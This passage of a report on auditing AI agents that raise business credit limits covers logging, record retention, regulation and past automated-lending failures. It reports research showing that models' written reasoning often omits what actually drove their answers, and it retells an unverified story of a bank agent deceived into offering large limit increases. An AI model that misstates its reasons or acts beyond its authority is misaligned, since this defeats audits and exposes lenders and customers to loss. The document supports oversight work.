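Changing the first record changes every later code. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which covers the whole record and produces a code so long that nobody can feasibly find a different record that produces the same code.

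A person who controls the entire log can alter a record and recalculate all the codes, or delete the newest records. The lender should therefore send the latest code every hour to storage that its own administrators cannot change, perhaps at its auditor. A recalculated chain will then not match the stored code. But the lender cannot use the chain to detect a record that was false from the start or a change that was never logged.

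The lender also needs to limit who can read the log, since it contains customers' account information and the messages they sent. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists logs and prompts among the new data for which a bank may need to govern access and retention.

### How long to keep records

Regulation B requires creditors to keep records of credit applications, but the retention periods for business credit are short. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep the application, the information it used and any written notice or reasons for 12 months after telling a business customer its decision. For customers with revenue above $1 million, trade credit and credit incident to factoring, the minimum is 60 days. It rises to 12 months if, within those 60 days, the customer asks in writing for the reasons or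 asks the lender to keep the records. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the case ends.

Keeping records for sixty days is not long enough to investigate a loss. In the earlier example, the timber merchant raised the joinery firm's limit on 1 January and the firm defaulted on 29 July. If the firm had also requested the increase and heard the decision on 1 January, the merchant could have deleted the record on 2 March, one day after the firm first went above its old limit.

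The retention periods also cover adverse actions on existing accounts. They do not seem to apply to an increase the customer never requested, because it involves neither an application nor an adverse action. The lender may therefore have the least legal duty to keep evidence when an agent raises limits on its own initiative.

If a computer system decides mechanically, using only the items that staff entered from a written application, the regulation allows the lender to keep just those items. This rule would probably not cover an agent that also reads accounts and emails.

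Some lenders will need to keep records for longer under the separate US rule on small-business lending data, which has a compliance date of 1 January 2028 (CFPB, 2026). Lenders must keep evidence of compliance for at least three years after their data are due, and the CFPB says this evidence is likely to include the applications. The rule does not cover trade credit, according to the copy on BankersOnline.

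A lender has good reason to keep records of credit limit increases for as long as the customer can use the credit, and for several years afterwards. If it kept them for only a year, it could not reconstruct the early decisions in an error like Commonwealth Bank's, which lasted four years.

### Whether the agent's explanation is the real reason

The bakery's record shows that the agent opened the accounts, but not that they influenced its proposal. The line about December orders is only the agent's own explanation.

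The evidence suggests that an AI agent's recorded reasoning is useful as a clue to why it acted but unreliable as proof. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* gives this reasoning too much weight when it recommends recording it so that investigators can audit an agent's "intent".

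Those models are old, and the test did not involve lending, so the percentages may not hold for a current credit agent. Still, an agent might raise a limit because a salesperson falsely claimed that the finance director had agreed, then say it did so because the customer pays on time.

A lender can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the agent gave prompt payment as its reason for proposing $48,000 for the bakery. The lender first runs the agent 20 times on a copy of the file, because it can give different answers to the same file, and it proposes $48,000 in 18 of those runs. The lender then adds several late payments to the copy and runs the agent 20 more times. If the agent still proposes $48,000 in 17 of them, prompt payment was probably not the reason. This test shows how the agent behaves with such files, but it cannot prove what caused the original decision.

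### Reading the log

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* classifies logging as a detective control, meaning that it helps people find problems but does not prevent them. Logs reveal problems only if someone checks them, so the lender needs regular checks by people or software independent of the agent.

#### Daily reconciliation

Each morning, a separate program can compare the ledger with the log. The invented lender's 2,000 customers start the day with limits totalling $80 million. The log contains six increases totalling $46,000 and one cut of $5,000, so the limits should now total $80,041,000. If the ledger shows $80,059,000, then $18,000 was added without a record, perhaps through a bulk import that bypassed the rule engine.

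The program should compare each customer's limit as well as the total, because an unrecorded increase for one customer and an equal cut for another would cancel out in the total. It should also repeat the authority tests and confirm that the email system sent each notice. These checks cannot find an increase that followed every rule but was based on misread accounts.

#### Sampling

For that, a credit manager has to read some of the files. A random sample works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the agent makes 125 increases in a month and misreads the accounts in two of them. A random sample of 20 has only about a 30 per cent chance of including either:

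1 − (105 × 104) ÷ (125 × 124) ≈ 0.30

The manager should therefore also read the files where a mistake is most likely or would cost most, such as those for large increases, increases just under a threshold and customers with new owners. The random sample is still necessary because the agent may make mistakes in files that look safe. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework similarly mentions monitoring average performance and watching for rare events that could cause material harm.

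#### Alerts on unusual volumes

At 125 increases a month, the agent makes about six each working day. If customers' requests arrive independently, a day with 14 or more increases would occur by chance about once a year, so an alert set at 14 a day would cause few false alarms. A batch of 100 mistaken increases would trigger it immediately.

A smaller rise is harder to spot. If a change to the agent's instructions raises the average from six credit limit increases a day to nine, most days will stay below the daily alert level of 14. The lender can add a weekly alert at 45 increases, compared with the usual 30. It should rarely go off by chance and would catch this rise in about half of all weeks.

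An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to prepare to suspend an agent, revoke its access, preserve its prompts and logs, and reverse unauthorised actions. The lender should copy the logs before it changes anything, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong.

#### Replaying past decisions

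A lender can also use saved data to see what a new model would have done. Suppose the lender replays 300 old increases and the new model would have refused 40 of them. Six of those 40 customers (15 per cent) defaulted, compared with nine of the other 260 (about 3.5 per cent). If the lender usually loses $5,600 per default and earns a margin of $400 on each customer who doesn't default, refusing the 40 increases would have avoided $33,600 in losses and given up $13,600 in margin, for a net gain of $20,000.

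That is encouraging but weak evidence. With so few customers, the true default rate in the refused group could plausibly be from about 6 to 30 per cent, a range that includes the lender's break-even rate of 6.7 per cent. The replay also can't assess customers whom the old model refused and the new one would accept, because nobody knows how they would have used the credit.

When a lender tests a new model on past decisions, it must give the model only the information available at the time of each decision, or hindsight will skew the results. To find customers harmed by a faulty payment feed, the lender should instead replay the decisions with corrected data.

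Replaying an agent takes more care than replaying a predictive model. The agent must work on a copy of the ledger so that it cannot change real limits, and each file must be run several times. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) warns that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or a vendor updates the model. If the vendor of a rented language model has withdrawn the old version, the lender can compare the new agent only with the old agent's recorded actions.

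### US supervisors

US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. A footnote leaves AI agents out of scope but adds that a bank's risk management and governance practices should still guide its controls on any tool the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that supervisors' general expectations still apply to these tools.

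In the invented lender's system, SR 26-2 would cover the model that estimates the bakery's default probability, but not the agent or the rule engine. For that model, the guidance recommends comparing predictions with outcomes, monitoring performance, keeping adequate documentation and having independent experts challenge the model. These principles also apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

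The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

In April, the OCC also said that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) explains, but it helps supervisors decide whether to write some. In July, the consultancy Charles River Associates still described the request as planned (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has separately asked for comments on its IT examinations and mentioned agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

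The OCC then addressed agents directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for OCC examiners. The title uses the federal government's new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, and its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

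Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers. The most critical tier covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, which would probably include an agent that raises limits without human approval. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), examiners may also treat an action outside the agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the agent had raised the bakery's limit to $52,000 without the required signature, the breach would matter even if the bakery repaid everything.

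The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank without an audit log could still find it hard to satisfy an examiner, because the framework lists documentation and auditability among its 16 components.

### The EU and Singapore

The EU AI Act sets binding logging rules for high-risk AI, which includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems must record events automatically. Their users must keep any logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

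An agent that assesses only companies falls outside this category, but one that assesses a self-employed joiner may not. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Act's right to an explanation began to apply on 2 August 2026, although it may have little effect on credit decisions until the other high-risk duties begin.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on proposed guidelines for managing AI risk that would cover AI agents as well as older models. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Unlike SR 26-2, the proposed guidelines would cover both a credit agent and the model it uses to predict defaults.

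### What binds a non-bank fintech

A fintech without a banking licence may face few direct rules on its agent's logs:

| Rule or guidance | Effect on a non-bank fintech that lends to businesses |
|---|---|
| Regulation B | Binding in the US |
| SR 26-2 | Not binding; written for banks |
| OCC framework | Not binding; written for the OCC's examiners |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU, but the credit-scoring duties cover only natural persons |
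| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Would apply only to institutions the authority regulates |

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* applies to creditors generally. US state supervisors issued an AI examination framework in September 2026, which could matter to a fintech with a state lending licence.

Many fintechs lend through a partner bank, which remains accountable for the risks. Mayer Brown thinks supervisors' expectations of the bank will reach the fintech through that partnership. For example, the bank's contract might require the fintech to keep logs for five years and give the bank's auditors access to them. The contract would bind the fintech even though the supervisors' guidance does not. US agencies have also proposed revising their guidance on such relationships so that banks match their checks to the risk each partner poses, according to The Paypers' *US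 agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. A fintech whose agent can commit the bank's money without human approval should expect more checks than one that only collects applications.

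## Recorded failures of automated credit decisions

A bank's internal records usually become public only when a regulator or an official inquiry demands them, so the best-documented failures come from large banks, and most concern consumers. The failures at Commonwealth Bank, Westpac and Hello Digit show how long faulty automation can run and who eventually notices, although none involved an AI agent raising a business customer's credit limit.

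### Commonwealth Bank's missing housing costs

In July 2011, Commonwealth Bank of Australia began to assess applications for personal overdrafts automatically. An overdraft lets a customer spend more than the account holds, up to a limit. A program called a serviceability calculator used the applicant's income and expenses to work out whether they could afford the debt.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and consumer lending, reported in *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016) that the calculator contained a programming error. For some applicants, the calculator replaced the declared housing cost with $0 and the declared living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower.

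Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and declares $1,800 in rent and $2,400 in living expenses, a shortfall of $200. If the calculator counted rent as $0 and replaced the declared living expenses with a $1,700 benchmark, it would show a surplus of $2,300. Commonwealth Bank did approve some customers whose declared expenses exceeded their declared income.

The error lasted four years, until September 2015. In that time, Commonwealth Bank approved 9,577 overdrafts that it should have declined and set 1,152 limits too high. The bank described this as fewer than 2 per cent of its personal overdraft customers. The Guardian's *CBA admits it failed to find system error for four years* (2018) reports that the bank received 331,000 applications over the same period, so the errors affected about 3 per cent of applications.

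#### Why sampling missed it

Clive van Horen, the bank's executive in charge of retail products, told the Royal Commission, a national inquiry into bank misconduct, that "a number of controls" had failed to detect the error, the broadcaster SBS reported. One of them was a check on samples of lending decisions, according to The New Daily's *Royal Commission* (2018).

If 3 per cent of applications led to a wrong approval, a random sample of 100 had about a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one. Over four years, the bank's samples probably contained several wrong approvals. Reviewers may have confirmed that each decision matched the calculator's figures without comparing those figures with the application form. A credit manager who samples an agent's increases could make the same mistake by reading only the agent's summary of a customer's accounts.

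Two easier checks could have found the error much earlier. The fault was there from the system's first day, so a test application with a known rent would have exposed it before launch if the tester had triggered the fault and checked the rent the calculator used. After launch, a monthly count of approved customers with no housing costs might have looked suspiciously high.

#### Discovery and cost

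The Consumer Action Legal Centre, an advocacy group, first raised concerns about the bank's overdraft application process, and ASIC began asking questions. A new manager at the bank then reviewed the system and found the error on 1 September 2015. The bank fixed it within three weeks and told ASIC in early November.

Commonwealth Bank paid A$180,000 in penalties, which was not an admission of guilt under Australian law, and wrote off about A$2.5 million in overdraft balances, or about A$230 for each wrong decision. Some of the customers might have repaid, so the write-off does not measure the bank's credit losses.

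The cost was low mainly because the overdrafts were small. Three-quarters were for less than A$500, according to The New Daily. If each of the 10,729 wrong decisions had added A$10,000 to a business customer's limit, the bank would have offered about A$107 million of credit by mistake.

The bank's overdraft customers increased from 120,000 to 550,000 in the first three years. Managers can miss this kind of error during rapid growth, because they may attribute a rise in approvals to a successful product. A year after the fix, a committee that included the chief executive still found that data management was "underfunded".

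### A fault in the same bank's business overdrafts

The closest of these cases to business credit also comes from Commonwealth Bank, but it concerns interest charges, not limits. From 29 December 2011 to 31 March 2018 (ASIC, *Notice of Filing*, 2021), the bank's systems overcharged some customers with business overdrafts. In one product, customers paid 33.94 per cent instead of 16 per cent, according to iTnews' *CBA admits it took years to fix a code problem*. On a balance of A$50,000, the difference would add almost A$9,000 a year.

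A customer reported Commonwealth Bank's overcharging on 25 June 2015, according to Mortgage Business' *RC scrutinises CBA over response to interest rate error*. The bank changed its code, but the change did not fully work, and finishing the repair took another year. The bank reported in *CBA acknowledges ASIC proceedings* (2020) that it had refunded A$3.74 million to 2,269 customers, about A$1,650 each on average. ASIC took the bank to court, and the bank did not defend the case. ASIC (2021) criticised the bank for not taking adequate steps after it identified the error, which left customers paying too much.

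A program that compared the rate charged on each account with the rate in its contract would probably have found the fault within a month. It would also have shown that the first repair had failed. After correcting an agent's instructions, a lender should likewise recheck every customer's limit to confirm that the correction worked.

The bank could also learn of the error from its customers, because a business that pays double interest has a reason to complain. It could not expect the same warning about a wrong limit increase, since a business that receives too much credit may be pleased, or may not notice until it needs the money.

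### Westpac's credit card letters

At Westpac, another of Australia's four largest banks, the software worked as designed, but the design left out facts that the regulator expected the bank to check.

Between 2011 and 2014, Westpac wrote to more than a million credit card customers to offer them higher limits. Its system chose them by analysing their spending and repayments with the bank. It rated most of them low risk and ran only automated checks on them, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Westpac most resistant to banking laws*. Westpac did not ask about their current income or whether they still had a job. More than 247,000 customers accepted.

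This resembles an approval threshold based on risk grade. The weakness was that the grade came from the bank's own data, in which a customer who lost a job last month and is making card payments from savings looks the same as one who is still employed. A supplier that grades customers only on how promptly they pay has the same problem, because a joinery firm can lose its largest contract and still pay this month's invoices on time.

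#### A known gap

Westpac knew from September 2012 that the regulator, ASIC, expected banks to ask about income and employment. According to Banking Day's *Profit motive trumped compliance at Westpac*, Rowena Orr, senior counsel assisting the Royal Commission, told the inquiry that the bank chose to ignore this guidance until late 2014. ASIC had reviewed card issuers' invitations in 2014. According to ASIC's notes, which were tendered to the Royal Commission, Westpac changed its practices only when it faced a direct threat of legal action. The bank amended its process in March 2015.

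Orr blamed the bank for putting profit ahead of the recommendations of its own compliance staff, and for paying bankers bonuses based on the number of limit increases. The bank therefore lacked someone with the power to stop the programme. The European Banking Authority has suggested giving risk staff a veto, which would address this weakness only if the bank protected those who used it.

#### The cost to Westpac

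Westpac provided about A$11.3 million to some 3,400 customers, made up of A$3 million in refunded fees and interest and A$8.3 million in waived card balances, according to ASIC's *Westpac remediates credit card customers more than $11 million* (2018). The bank also agreed to pay A$1 million towards financial counselling and education (ASIC, 2016).

Those 3,400 customers were about 1.4 per cent of the people who accepted a higher limit. This is not the system's error rate, because the bank reviewed only cases in which the cardholder later had financial difficulty. Some people may have struggled without telling the bank, and others may have got into difficulty for reasons unrelated to the increase.

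Westpac made a net profit of A$23 million from the increases in the years it sent the letters. That figure probably excludes the payments, which came later. If so, the bank still kept about A$10.7 million of the profit before its legal and review costs, which may partly explain why it was slow to change.

#### Consent as a partial brake

Westpac's customers had to accept an increase before it took effect. In a similar case, ANZ, another large Australian bank, sent about 330,000 letters offering customers overdrafts of A$500 or A$1,000 without checking whether the customers could afford them. Only 2,992 customers accepted, so the bank added at most about A$3 million of credit. If it had applied the overdrafts without waiting for customers to accept, it could have added as much as A$330 million. ANZ paid A$212,500 in penalties for failing to ask customers what limit they needed.

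Less than 1 per cent of customers at ANZ accepted the credit they were offered, but close to a quarter did at Westpac. A lender therefore cannot rely on customers ignoring its offers to keep its exposure down, particularly if customers who are short of money are the most likely to accept.

Customers may also give a bank a reason to stop raising their limits, but this only helps if the information reaches the person or software that sets them. The journalist Tom Ravlic describes a Commonwealth Bank customer who told the bank about gambling problems and still received higher card limits. It is unclear what mix of software and staff approved the increases.

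### UK complaints about limit increases

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. An investigator gives a first view, and either side can then ask an ombudsman to decide. Its case files are weaker evidence about automation than the Australian records, because a bank can raise a card limit using software, staff or both. They are more useful as evidence of how hard it is to defend an increase years later.

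In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3753774*, a Bank of Scotland customer complained that the bank had raised her limit irresponsibly. The bank denied this, but it no longer had details of the checks it had made, so it could not show that they were sound. The investigator found that the bank had not made a fair lending decision.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3759788*, the card issuer MBNA argued that the rules at the time required it to assess a customer's creditworthiness only before opening the account, so they did not cover a later increase. It also argued that the customer could afford the limit. The ombudsman provisionally upheld the complaint. A business lender that plans to reuse its original credit check for later increases should not assume that such an argument will succeed.

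In another complaint, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5816319* reports that Bank of Scotland used application data, credit files and statistics to decide that a customer could afford another £3,400 of credit. The investigator accepted that these checks were reasonable but thought the increase was unfair because it added £370 a month to the customer's commitments. The bank replied that the payments would be lower than that.

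Whether a customer can afford a credit limit depends heavily on how quickly they are expected to repay it. Ignoring interest, repaying £3,400 costs £340 a month over ten months but only about £94 a month over three years. The Australian government's legal reforms, as ASIC described them in 2018, require card issuers to test whether a customer could repay the whole limit within a set period, instead of whether they could meet the minimum payment. A lender that lets an agent judge affordability should set the repayment period itself, because the agent could otherwise make almost any increase look affordable by choosing a longer one.

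Experienced reviewers can also disagree about the same increase. Tesco Bank raised one customer's card limit from £14,000 to £16,000 in 2021. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6285367*, an investigator thought proper checks would have shown that the customer could not afford the increase, but the ombudsman disagreed in a provisional decision in March 2026. In a second case, *DRN 5553646*, the bank raised a different customer's limit to £8,300 after a credit file showed that other unsecured debts had grown to more than £27,000. The bank defended that increase by saying it had checked the file, reviewed the customer's account use and reassessed affordability.

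The ombudsman received 3,086 complaints about unaffordable or irresponsible credit card lending in the last quarter of 2023, up from 665 a year earlier, according to Credit Connect's *Credit card complaints hit all time high* (2024). The figures do not separate automated limit increases from other lending. The rise may partly reflect more firms bringing complaints for customers, as happened in the case of the £8,300 limit.

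### Hello Digit's automatic transfers

Hello Digit, a US savings app, did not lend money, but its software had more autonomy than the bank systems. It analysed customers' current accounts, decided how much they could save, and moved the money without asking them to approve each transfer. The company promised never to transfer more than a customer could afford. But according to the CFPB, the transfers regularly caused overdrafts, and Hello Digit received complaints about them daily.

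Hello Digit's customers had requested reimbursement nearly 70,000 times since 2017, and the company often refused. In August 2022 the CFPB fined it US$2.7 million. The company also had to pay at least US$68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*. The continuing complaints gave the company enough warning, but it did not stop the transfers. An automatic stop linked to the number of complaints could have limited the harm.

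### An unverified story about an AI agent

A post on the blog My Thought Garden describes a case that, if true, is a much closer example. An unnamed "major financial services firm" supposedly launched a customer service agent that was offering US$100,000 limit increases within 48 hours. A customer had claimed to be a wealthy person testing the system, and the agent could write directly to the bank's records.

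The post names no firm, gives no date and cites no document, so it is not evidence that the incident happened. It is also unclear whether the agent only promised higher limits, as in the post's first description, or the bank's system carried them out, as described later. The difference matters because a promise may lead to a complaint or dispute, while a changed limit lets the customer draw the money.

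The story is believable, and so a useful test case, because agents in tests have trusted false claims and made changes they should have refused. Under the hypothetical lender's authority table, the rule engine would send each of these requests to the finance director because each is for more than $50,000. The story is not evidence of how often such failures happen or what they cost.

A verified case would need a named lender, a date, and an account from the lender, a regulator, a court or an insolvency administrator. It would also need evidence that the agent changed the limit and that the customer drew on the increase and did not repay. Without such a case, the argument for controls on business credit agents has to rest on tests and on the failures of simpler software.

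### Separating automation from fraud and recession

A lender can lose money on automated limits even when the automation is not at fault. In a recession, customers default no matter who approved their credit. A fraudster whose forged accounts fool an agent might fool a careful analyst too.

The Commonwealth Bank figures are convincing because they compare what the bank approved with what it would have approved without the error. A business lender can make the same comparison by rerunning its decisions with corrected data.

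In a hypothetical case, the lender's payment feed fails during a recession and the agent raises 500 customers' limits by $10,000 each. Sixty of those customers default. With corrected data, the agent would have raised only 300 of the limits.

| | Customers | Defaults | Loss on the old balance | Loss on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases the agent would have made anyway | 300 | 16 | $435,200 | $89,600 |
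| Increases caused by the fault | 200 | 44 | $1,196,800 | $246,400 |
| Total | 500 | 60 | $1,632,000 | $336,000 |

Each defaulting customer owed $34,000 of old debt and $7,000 from the increase, and the lender lost 80 per cent of both. It lost almost $2 million in total, but the fault added only $246,400 of that. The other 156 customers with mistaken increases paid as agreed and brought in $62,400 of margin, which reduced the net cost of the fault to $184,000, or about 9 per cent of the total loss.

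The lender lost $2 million on customers whose limits an AI agent had raised, but the agent did far less harm than that figure suggests. The lower figure could also be too low. If some of the 44 customers defaulted because they had taken on more debt, the fault also caused part of the loss on their old balances. Replaying the decisions cannot settle this, because it shows which limits would have changed but not how the customers would have behaved.

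The same comparison works for fraud. If a customer submitted forged accounts and the agent would have raised the limit even with a working payment feed, the loss came from the forgery. If correct payment data would have stopped the increase, the faulty feed contributed to the loss.

### Why failures may go unreported

The failures at the Australian banks and Hello Digit became public because consumer groups, regulators or angry customers had a reason to pursue them. The Royal Commission then questioned bank executives in public. A supplier that loses money on its own customers' invoices may face no such scrutiny. It can record the loss as bad debt without explaining why it gave the customer so much credit.

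The law may not require a lender to report a mistaken increase in a company's credit limit. Commonwealth Bank did not report its overdraft error within ten days because it had received advice that the error did not breach the Corporations Act. The lending rules that ASIC enforced in that case and in Westpac's protect consumers, and a mistaken increase for a company may not break any similar rule.

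Companies also have reasons not to disclose failures. According to Duran and Kaye (2018), Van Horen told the Royal Commission that he had delayed letters to overcharged business customers because he feared misleading press reports just before a parliamentary hearing. ASIC's notes recorded an impression that Westpac disclosed problems only when it thought the regulator would find out anyway. A fintech looking for investors or a partner bank could be even more reluctant to admit that its agent had lent to the wrong customers.

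Some lenders may not know that an automated increase was a mistake. By the time the customer defaults, the loss can look like the result of an ordinary business failure. If the lender has deleted its records, as Bank of Scotland had in the ombudsman case, it may never trace the loss to the decision.

Public records can also lag by years. The AI Incident Database added the Hello Digit case (*Incident 1222*, 2025) in October 2025, three years after the CFPB's order. Agents that change credit limits are new, so a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of how often they fail.

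### Controls that were missing or failed

| Case | How long it lasted | Who raised or found the problem | Cost | Missing or failed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank: housing costs set to $0 | July 2011 to September 2015 | Consumer group and regulator, then a new manager | A$180,000 in penalties and about A$2.5m written off | Test of inputs before launch; sampling that compared decisions with application forms |
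| Commonwealth Bank: double interest on business overdrafts | December 2011 to March 2018 | A customer reported it in 2015 | A$3.74m in refunds, before any court penalty | Comparison of charges with contracts; test of the repair |
| Westpac: card limits raised without income checks | 2011 to March 2015 | Regulator | About A$11.3m for customers and A$1m for financial education and counselling | Current data on income and jobs; compliance staff with power to stop increases |
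| ANZ: unrequested overdraft offers | November 2014 to February 2015 | Regulator | A$212,500 in penalties | Check of what limit the customer needed |
| Bank of Scotland: no evidence for past increases | Not applicable | Customer | No overall figure | Records kept long enough to explain the decision |
| Hello Digit: transfers that caused overdrafts | Refund requests from 2017, order in 2022 | Customers, then regulator | US$2.7m fine and at least US$68,145 in redress | Automatic stop when complaints kept arriving |
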